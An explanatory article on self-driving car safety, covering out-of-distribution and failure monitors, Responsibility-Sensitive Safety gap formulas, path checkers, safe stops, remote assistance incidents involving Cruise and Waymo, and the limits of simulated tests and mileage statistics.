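|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar scenes | 499,995 | 9,499,905 | 9,999,900 |

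With a 5% false-alarm rate, a car that scored one scene a second would raise about 180 false alarms an hour and meet a truly unfamiliar scene about once every 28 hours. That is about 5,000 false alarms for each true one. To get one false alarm for each true one, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.001% without detecting fewer unfamiliar scenes.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and the real one depends on what counts as unfamiliar. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. Even if 0.03% of scenes were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise about 175 false alarms for each true one.

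Waiting for several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect. If errors were independent, three familiar scenes in a row would all raise false alarms only once in 8,000 times. But a robot's inputs are correlated over time, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) stress in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Training shuffles together images from many trips and kinds of weather, whereas a car on a single trip usually meets only one kind of weather. If a low sun triggers the detector once, it will probably keep doing so until the car turns a corner.

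### Tests on driving models

In 2020 there was no benchmark for whether a driving model could detect unfamiliar scenes and cope with them, so Filos and colleagues built one, called CARNOVEL, in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained models in one simulated town, then tested them on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns that the training did not include. For each model, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked for warning signs four seconds beforehand. Disagreement among an ensemble of models was a useful warning, but a single model's estimate of its plan's probability was not.

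Filos and colleagues also used the ensemble to choose the plan. Each network rated every plan, and the car took the one whose lowest rating was highest, so a good rating from one network could not make up for a terrible one from another. Success rose from 70% to 87.5% on hills compared with a similar planner that used a single network, and from 20% to 42% at roundabouts, where the car still failed more often than it succeeded.

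Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a monitor to predict failures directly rather than detect unfamiliar conditions. The monitor reads an end-to-end model's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map. Its score should rise when the car is within two seconds of a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from its route. The researchers tested it in closed loop with three driving models, on 44 simulated routes excluded from training. The warning figures below are for a threshold that gives false alarms in no more than 5% of safe moments.

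| Driving model | AUROC | PR-AUC | Failures with a warning | Average length of those warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.261 | 49.7% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.339 | 72.5% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.320 | 71.3% | 1.7 s |

PR-AUC combines the share of failures a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so unlike AUROC it falls when failures are rare. In the DriveTransformer test, about 8% of the moments probably came just before a failure, judging by the PR-AUC of 0.080 for another monitor that did no better than guessing. On real roads that share would be far smaller, and a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

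A 5% false-alarm rate also means about three seconds of alarm in every minute of trouble-free driving. Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds for these warning figures on the test routes themselves, which makes the results look better than they should. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand on other routes, their monitor warned of 43.7% of DriveTransformer's failures. A much simpler check, which measures how much the car's recent plans and controls have changed, warned of 60.1%. The new monitor still did better on UniAD and VAD.

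Warnings this short leave little time to react. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests another score one second before simulated collisions. The score takes only 3 or 4 milliseconds to compute, and it did well where cars merge, because driving that led to a collision there looked clearly different from normal driving. At 54 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in one second, which is barely enough to stop on dry asphalt and too little on wet.

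### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is useful for safety only if the car drives worse in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. It often does, but there are many exceptions. The car only has to leave the usual gap when it passes a cyclist in a dinosaur costume, even if it has never seen one before. Waymo's cars have driven between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes, although cones are a familiar sight.

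Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They used image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, altered photographs and deliberate attacks. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that never got this wrong. Even for new kinds of object, where it did best, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.

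The perfect detector also rejected images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Doubling the brightness of a set of photographs lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejected all the brightened photographs would discard about four correct answers for every error. The test used small photographs of animals and vehicles rather than road scenes, but the same reasoning applies to a car's cameras.

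A network can give a confident answer about a normal-looking image without having found what it needs in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check for this in aircraft. Engineers first identify the internal features the network relies on to locate the runway. If those features are absent during a landing, the system discards the network's answer.

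A car's planner can also fail when its perception is working. Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its simulated collisions. A detector that looks for strange objects would probably not have raised an alarm, because the other vehicle was an ordinary one. A detector that scores the whole situation might have done better, since a vehicle coming straight at the car is rare in the training data.

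The same odd scene can also be safe or dangerous depending on what the car does. If a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard, the car should carry on, and braking hard could cause a crash. If a fire hose lies across the road at a fire, the car should stop rather than drive over it. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor that judges the action together with the scene. A vision-language model receives a short video that ends before the outcome is clear, and chooses whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this choice with what the car did.

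On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77.3% of the wrong actions, compared with 53.6% when the same model assessed each video in a single step. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the correct actions, up from 7.2%. A variant that relied on people to mark the moment of decision in each clip caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. That variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, so for now the method is better suited to reviewing recordings than to live driving.

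### Judging a detector by the driving

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. Sinha and colleagues go further and argue for judging errors by their effect on the whole system's decisions. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unusual bird in the distance will probably come to no harm, but one that fails to detect a nearby tree may crash, so a score that treats the two errors alike is a poor measure of safety.

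Dario and colleagues use three measures to evaluate a monitor. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 40 of those along with 100 that the model got right. The safety gain is the 40 errors caught, the residual hazard is the 10 missed, and the availability cost is the 100 correct answers lost. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is and what the car does after an alarm.

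*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector that measures how well a robot performs its task in a new environment. It raises an alarm only if the results are worse than expected from training, with a guaranteed level of statistical confidence. New wallpaper would not trigger it unless the robot started hitting obstacles. But the robot has to act in the new environment before the detector has any results to measure, which is a serious drawback for a car approaching a hazard at speed.

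OOD detection is still useful, even though there is a strong case for judging detectors by driving outcomes. A monitor that predicts failures has to learn from examples of failure, which are so rare on real roads that Liang and colleagues took theirs from a simulator. A monitor trained on known failures may also miss a new kind. An OOD detector can learn from ordinary driving alone. The York review adds that even if a car handles an unfamiliar scene well, its developers cannot guarantee safety there, because they built their safety case for the intended domain.

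False alarms also matter less if the car doesn't act on them. A car that braked 180 times an hour for no reason would be useless and dangerous. If it only saved a recording each time, engineers could rank the recordings by score and review the top few. Sinha and colleagues want robots to select retraining data in a similar way, by keeping the inputs on which the model is most uncertain. They argue that saving only the moments around an incident would collect too little data, because a reliable system rarely fails even when its learned components often make errors.

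## What keeps the car safe when its learned planner is wrong?

Developers surround a learned planner with software that checks each planned path and can reject or change it. If no acceptable path is left, the car stops, and a person may remotely advise it on what to do next. In simulation, these checks prevent many collisions but can leave more cars stuck. Incidents in San Francisco and Austin between 2023 and 2026 showed that stopping can also be dangerous and that human advisers make mistakes.

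### A simple checker for a complicated planner

Checking a path is easier than choosing one. A planner has to pick from a huge number of possible paths while other drivers react to the car. A checker only has to test whether one path comes too close to something, leaves the road, runs a red light or needs more grip than the tyres have. Engineers can write those tests as formulas and look up afterwards which test a path failed.

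*DriveSafer* (2026) reports that even the best end-to-end models still have catastrophic failures that simple rule-based planners easily avoid. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, make another argument for written rules in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. They point out that a model trained to predict human driving learns common behaviour even when it is incorrect. Most drivers roll slowly through stop signs, so the model learns to do the same, and more recordings of the same habit will not correct it.

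Designs differ in what happens when a path fails a safety check. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two earlier systems. SafetyNet changes an end-to-end model's path if the car could not physically follow it, or if the path breaks a traffic rule or is likely to cause a collision. FusionAssurance always calculates the final path itself, staying close to the model's proposal while keeping away from obstacles. A diagram in Nvidia's product brief for its Halos safety system shows a third design, with a conventional modular system running beside the end-to-end model. The car follows either the model's validated plan or a fallback plan.

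### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of checkable rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye. It turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

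d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the self-driving car, which is behind | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the self-driving car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most it may accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | The least it will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
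| B | The hardest the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula assumes the worst case these values allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the self-driving car is still accelerating. During its half-second response time, the self-driving car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres, or about 2.2 seconds of driving.

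This rule does not restrict the planner while the gap is larger than the safe minimum. When the gap becomes too small, the car has its response time to react and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. If the car stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores it or stops the car in time, because the formula allows for the worst case. Each new episode also starts from a safe gap, so the same reasoning applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for motion along the lane. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

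RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided other road users stay within the assumed limits. It cannot prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a busy freeway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

The guarantee also depends on the car's own brakes and the road. On packed snow a car might brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 4, and the formula then requires a gap of 100.9 metres, or 5 seconds of driving. If the software still uses 4 and keeps a gap of 43.2 metres, the car can hit the stationary vehicle in front at about 15 m/s (55 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it assumes more grip than the car has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for rain, ice and snow, but the software has to select the right one.

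How hard the front car is assumed to brake is partly a policy choice. If it could stop instantly, as it nearly does when it hits a lorry, the safe gap in the example would be 68.2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. A regulator that chose 8 m/s² as the front car's maximum braking would accept some crashes behind cars that stop faster.

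### How a checker can miss what the planner missed

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates safe gaps from the positions and speeds that the car's perception system supplies, so it can't calculate a gap to something the car hasn't detected. Wrong forecasts can also make a safety checker approve an unsafe action. A checker that relied on the Uber software's early forecasts of Elaine Herzberg's movement in Tempe would have let the car keep driving.

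Several current designs share at least some perception between planner and checker. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a General Motors (GM) design in which one set of networks processes the sensor data for the whole system. The path generator uses the result, and the guardrails that check its paths can use object tracks and maps decoded from the same networks. Similarly, in Waymo's 2025 account of its foundation model, the component that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. Waymo calls the onboard checking layer separate but does not say whether it has any sensing of its own.

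Mobileye's designers try to make the sensors' errors independent. With three sensors, the car could brake whenever any one of them signals a hazard, but Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* notes that this triples the chance of braking unnecessarily. A majority vote avoids that problem for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake hard. It does not work for tasks like locating the lane, because three systems may produce three different results.

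Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz propose an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary system estimates where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback system's estimate instead. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, the combination fails about 3 times in a million decisions.

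But suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three systems, such as an odd object missing from all their training data. Those shared failures alone would occur 100 times in a million decisions, so the combination would fail more than 30 times as often as it would if the systems were independent. Separate sensors help, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that the training should be separate too. They prove, for a deliberately simple mathematical model, that one network trained on all the sensors together can stay at the error rate of a single sensor for a long time.

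A checker also enforces only the rules it is given. An empty lane behind a row of cones passes any test for collisions. Waymo's cars already had a checking layer when they drove into closed freeway lanes. Shashua gives a similar example in Schwiger (2026), *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. If a police officer blocks a lane and signals to a car, a safety system can keep the car from hitting the officer but doesn't interpret the signal as an instruction. Mobileye is developing a slower reasoning layer for such scenes.

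### Fewer collisions, more stuck cars

In 2026, two research groups measured the effect of checkers using Fail2Drive, a set of short simulated routes with rare hazards. Each pair of routes presents the same type of hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and layouts and once with unfamiliar ones.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to the end-to-end driving model TFv6 without retraining it. The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, speeding, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. Each rule limits the throttle, brake or steering, and the guard always chooses the permitted command closest to the model's original command. For example, if a car can brake at 4 m/s² and a red light is 20 metres away, the highest speed from which it can stop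 in time is √(2 × 4 × 20), or about 12.6 m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the guard brakes.

| Measure, on TFv6 | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

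The guard helped most where the model was weakest and did little harm elsewhere. However, the success rates without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while those with it come from the researchers' own runs, so variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

In one scene, the model drove towards a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road. The guard stopped the car because it also used radar, which detects solid objects without identifying them. In another, the model steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car there. The simulation recorded this as a timeout, but a real car would be stopped in the path of oncoming traffic. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can block an unsafe command but can't plan a safe path, and that it responds only to what the perception system detects.

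*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows more directly what happens when a system rejects plans without having better ones. It tested a different model, SparseDriveV2, adding protections one at a time. The results are averages over familiar and unfamiliar routes.

| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Plus rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Plus a second look at the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
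| Plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| All of these, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule checks alone removed 79% of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because cars that no longer crashed often got stuck. The second look uses extra detectors and a vision-language model to find missed objects and remove false ones, so the checker no longer depends entirely on the driving model's perception. Recovery manoeuvres such as reversing or driving round an obstacle then got many stuck cars moving, but collisions nearly tripled from their lowest level. The last row shows that better perception would still help.

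The same team tried simpler protections on 160 of the routes. Adding RSS braking lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, although the average driving score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose slightly. A monitor that slowed the car whenever the model seemed uncertain lowered the success rate to 46.3%, which shows how much success could fall if a car braked for every out-of-distribution alarm. The team used its own versions of rival methods, with one run per route, so the comparison may favour *AutoAgent0*.

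AutoAgent0's recovery decisions also take seconds, because a vision-language model chooses the manoeuvre. This delay may be acceptable for a stationary car but not for one approaching a hazard at speed. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* avoids vision-language models in its safety layer because they can be slow and can describe things that are not there.

Companies have published less about these safeguards. Nvidia describes deterministic, rule-based guardrails, including automatic emergency braking, that can work alongside its Alpamayo models, and GM describes checks on physics, drivable space and safety margins. Neither account includes a measured effect on crashes. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that comparison covers the whole system, so outsiders can't tell how much its checking layer contributes.

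### When stopping goes wrong

If no acceptable plan remains, or if a sensor or computer fails, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which Waymo (2020) calls a safe stop.

The safest place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car that can no longer detect what is ahead should probably stop in its lane at once, even though another vehicle may run into it, while one that has lost only one of several cameras can usually continue to the kerb or the next exit. Leaving the lane removes the risk of being hit from behind, but the car needs working perception to do it, and that may be what has failed.

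Pulling over was the wrong choice for a driverless car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the car, which was operated by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

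Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and had therefore tried to move the car out of traffic. That would be reasonable after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash. In this case, the car had already stopped successfully, and moving it again caused a second injury.

A path checker would probably not have prevented this, because the software did not recognise that the woman was under the car and the way to the kerb looked clear. RSS forbids a stopped car from setting off in a dangerous situation, but it judges danger only from the road users the car detects. A better default after hitting something is to stay still until there is positive evidence that nobody is underneath. The car will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than moving with someone under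 it. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a crash like this one.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite the crash as an example of how one mishandled interaction can stall a deployment programme.

Even when stopping is the right response, someone else may have to deal with the stopped car. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car, and reports at least six similar interventions by emergency workers.

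### What a remote adviser can and cannot do

A stopped or hesitant car can also ask a remote human assistant to answer a question or suggest a route. People can often interpret a scene that no engineer foresaw, such as a hand-written detour sign or a crowd leaving a stadium. Without their help, a cautious car might stay stopped in the road until someone came to collect it.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows the benefit of involving a person before the car moves after a crash. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The Cruise car had made the same kind of move by itself after misidentifying what it had hit.

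Remote assistance is too slow to replace emergency braking. At 35 mph a car covers about 78 metres in 5 seconds, and a remote agent needs time to look at the scene before answering. The car must therefore be able to slow down or stop safely while it waits. The scene may also change before the answer arrives.

Human help can run short when many cars need it at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across large parts of the city. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, and that the mayor asked for their removal. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at the same time that requests backed up,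 and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Requests for remote help can suddenly exceed what the agents can handle. In a simple model, 1,000 cars share 10 remote agents, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the agents can handle 20 requests a minute. If each car drives for four hours between requests, about 4 requests arrive each minute and the agents are mostly idle. In a power cut, each car might need help after every 10 minutes of driving. The agents can then keep only about 200 cars moving, while the other 800 wait about 40 minutes each.

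Hiring enough agents for the worst day would be expensive, and most would be idle on ordinary days. A better remedy is for cars to send fewer requests for help when many of them face the same problem. Waymo said after the power cut that it would send its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This makes the fleet less dependent on its agents, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the car may be wrong.

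**Attention** failed in Austin on 12 January 2026, in an incident for which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

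The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the agent, who was also in Novi, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

The car's first decision was correct, and asking for help made the outcome worse. It is unclear from the account why the agent answered no. The agent may have misread the images or not looked carefully enough, or the images may not have shown the lights clearly. Agents can easily stop looking closely if most questions have an obvious answer, much as Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road.

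The system also gave the remote agent's answer too much authority. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus has its signals on, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time. If the agent says no, there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are on, because the car's own evidence was strong. That risk is far too high when children may be crossing. Developers could let a remote answer make the car more cautious at any time, but require a second opinion or a view of the retracted stop arms before an answer can override a stop like this one.

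A December recall had already changed these cars' software for handling school buses. Carrier Management (2026) reports at least 19 illegal passes of school buses in Austin since the start of the school year. It quotes Waymo's reply that none caused a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station.

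Waymo also had a simpler fallback, which was to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the school district asked for this and Waymo refused. The pause would have reduced service, but it would not have depended on a planner, a checker or an agent interpreting the scene correctly.

Outsiders can't calculate how often remote agents make such mistakes. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their agents intervene, and all of them refused to say. School Bus Fleet reports that Markey also found that delays between car and agent varied widely and that each company set its own limit for an unsafe delay. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas, and a substantial share of its agents had no American driving licence. The rules for passing a school bus differ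 between countries, so an agent who has never driven under the local rules may not know what to look for, although a licence would not guarantee the right answer.

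## What can tests and driven miles show about rare situations?

Simulated tests can expose failures in rare situations, but they can't show how often those failures would happen in traffic. Miles driven on real roads give a fleet's overall crash rate, and Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers on comparable city streets. But even hundreds of millions of miles contain few examples of any one rare situation, and earlier miles become weaker evidence each time the software changes.

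### High scores that collapse on new scenarios

Researchers often test driving models on Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score, out of 100, combines how much of each route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) added 100 scenarios with work zones, jaywalkers and road users hidden behind vehicles or buildings. They tested two published end-to-end models on these scenarios without retraining. LEAD's score fell from 94.70 on the original benchmark to 39.95, and SimLingo's from 85.07 to 41.00.

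| Scenario | Routes | LEAD: score | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo: score | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Jaywalkers | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |

Sahu and colleagues call these hazards common, not rare, and the models had been trained in the same simulated towns. The models therefore failed in conditions far more ordinary than the rare situations that cause the most concern.

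In one scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible to LEAD's cameras for 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. Steady braking on a wet road would have cut its speed by about 21 km/h in that time. With SimLingo, the child was visible for only 0.65 seconds, and the car hit the child at 35.9 km/h. Had it braked fully from that speed as soon as the child became visible, it would still have hit the child at about 24 km/h, so its main mistake was approaching too fast for the visibility.

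On a stricter score proposed in the same study, LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. Most of that further drop comes from jerky driving, since the extra safety penalties alone lower LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88. Some groups of routes are also small. LEAD's 7 collisions on 10 jaywalking routes are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The comparison includes no careful human driver or hand-coded driving program on the same routes, so it is unclear how high a good driver would score.

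### Close to the human path but more dangerous

Other tests compare a model's planned path with the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that the usual measures of this kind miss a lot of danger. In their method, FluidTest, people look at both paths and judge whether the model's path adds a threat that the human's did not. AI agents then sort each threat into one of 32 types, drawn from California's driver handbook, and check the evidence for it. Human reviewers decide the cases the agents cannot settle.

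The researchers applied this to 151 scenes from a public Waymo dataset of difficult driving. Poutine, a planner they had to rebuild because its makers had not released it, added a threat in 65% of the scenes, while another planner, RAP, did so in 51%. Yet Poutine stayed closer to the human path, with an average distance of 2.44 metres over five seconds, compared with 2.62 metres for RAP.

The dataset also has a score that compares each path with a few reference paths rated by people, but 40% of the highest-scoring paths still added a threat. One planner got a perfect 10 for a path that did not yield to a cyclist, although the human driver had yielded. The top-rated reference path had the same fault.

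Not every threat is a near-crash. About half of Poutine's failures were in a category for poor-quality driving. Its paths added a collision threat in 17% of scenes, and RAP's did so in 9%. The labels also depend on judgement. Three of the researchers agreed with each other on 79% of scenes, and two outside annotators were less consistent. The test was also open-loop.

Sun and colleagues argue that FluidTest picks out scenes that are hard for any planner, because the failures of two planners, Poutine and RAP, overlap by 73%. The overlap was only 25% when they took each planner's worst 10% of scenes by human-rating score. This comparison is uneven because frequent failures overlap more by chance. If one planner fails in 65% of scenes, about 65% of another planner's failures will fall in those same scenes by chance, compared with about 10% for the worst-10% sets.

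### What research models reveal about commercial cars

LEAD and SimLingo are research models that drive in a simulator. In these tests they had no remote assistance, and no separate layer checked their paths. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on Waymo's or Tesla's current software.

Failure rates from research software are no guide to those of a commercial robotaxi. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source Level 4 ADS, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. At that rate, Waymo would have had more than 800,000 crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

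The lessons about testing apply no matter who built the planner. A high score covers only the situations in the test, and similarity to human driving is a poor measure of safety. The research models' trouble with work zones also resembles the problems behind Waymo's closed-lane recalls, although the causes may differ.

Tests like these are most useful for finding weaknesses. One failure in a realistic test is enough to show that a version has a weakness, but a version that passes a hundred tests may still have one. Liu and colleagues, for example, discovered several previously unknown unsafe scenarios for Autoware.

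### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Engineers can build by hand only the scenarios they think of. Generative models can produce many more, including scenes that no test car has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's version generates matching camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the other road users, and they can set the weather with a text description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

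The sensor readings in such scenes are hard to check. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, so Waymo had to train it further to produce lidar readings, and few real lidar recordings of tornadoes exist for comparison. Waymo says realism is highest when a simulation starts from real footage, such as a dashcam video. That is plausible, but it means realism is least certain in scenes without such footage, where the simulator is most needed. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely generated scenes match real ones.

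The simulated scene must also respond correctly to what the car does. If the car drives into deep water, the simulator has to show it losing grip and stalling. A simulator trained mostly on uneventful driving may instead show the car driving through normally, and a planner trained in that simulator could learn to treat floods as harmless.

Two months after Waymo showed its simulated flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars slowed down for flood water on the road but did not stop. Waymo has not said how its software drove in the simulated flood, or whether it used the scene to test a release, so the incident does not show that the simulation was wrong. But a company may be able to simulate a hazard without having taught its cars to handle it.

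Developers can check how well a simulator matches reality for hazards that their cars have already met. They could recreate 100 real floods in the simulator and see whether the car makes the same decisions as it did on the road. Good agreement would justify some trust in simulated floods, but not in simulations of hazards the cars have never met, such as an elephant on the road.

Simulation can be used to estimate how often a car fails when it meets a hazard, but even if the simulator is perfect, we need real-world data to know how often the hazard occurs. If a car fails in 2% of simulated floods and meets a flood once every million miles, it will fail in a flood once every 50 million miles on average. If it meets a flood every 100,000 miles, it will fail once every 5 million.

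Real crashes are a firmer basis for tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulation of its own car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes came from human mistakes, so they can't include mistakes that only a driverless car would make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

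Developers also use invented hazards for training. In *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model rewrote the path of a nearby vehicle while a planner was learning in the CARLA simulator, making the vehicle brake suddenly or cut in. In hard tests, the planner's crash rate averaged 34% over three towns, compared with 48% and 57% for planners trained by two other methods.

The new planner's advantage was smaller in normal traffic (21% against 25% and 29%). In one town it had 11 collisions per kilometre, while another planner with the same crash rate had 0.75. The hard tests took their dangerous manoeuvres from the same short list as the training, so they show that the planner got better at hazards on that list, but not that it got better at unforeseen ones.

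### What a clean record can prove

Real roads remove doubts about realism, but rare events leave little data there. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of what a clean record proves. Suppose that an event happens λ times per mile on average, independently and at a constant rate. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The highest rate that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

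e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives a million miles without an event, that shows with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below about 3 per million miles. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one event over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

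Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the smaller figure. However, the rule of three applies only if there were no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its results and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

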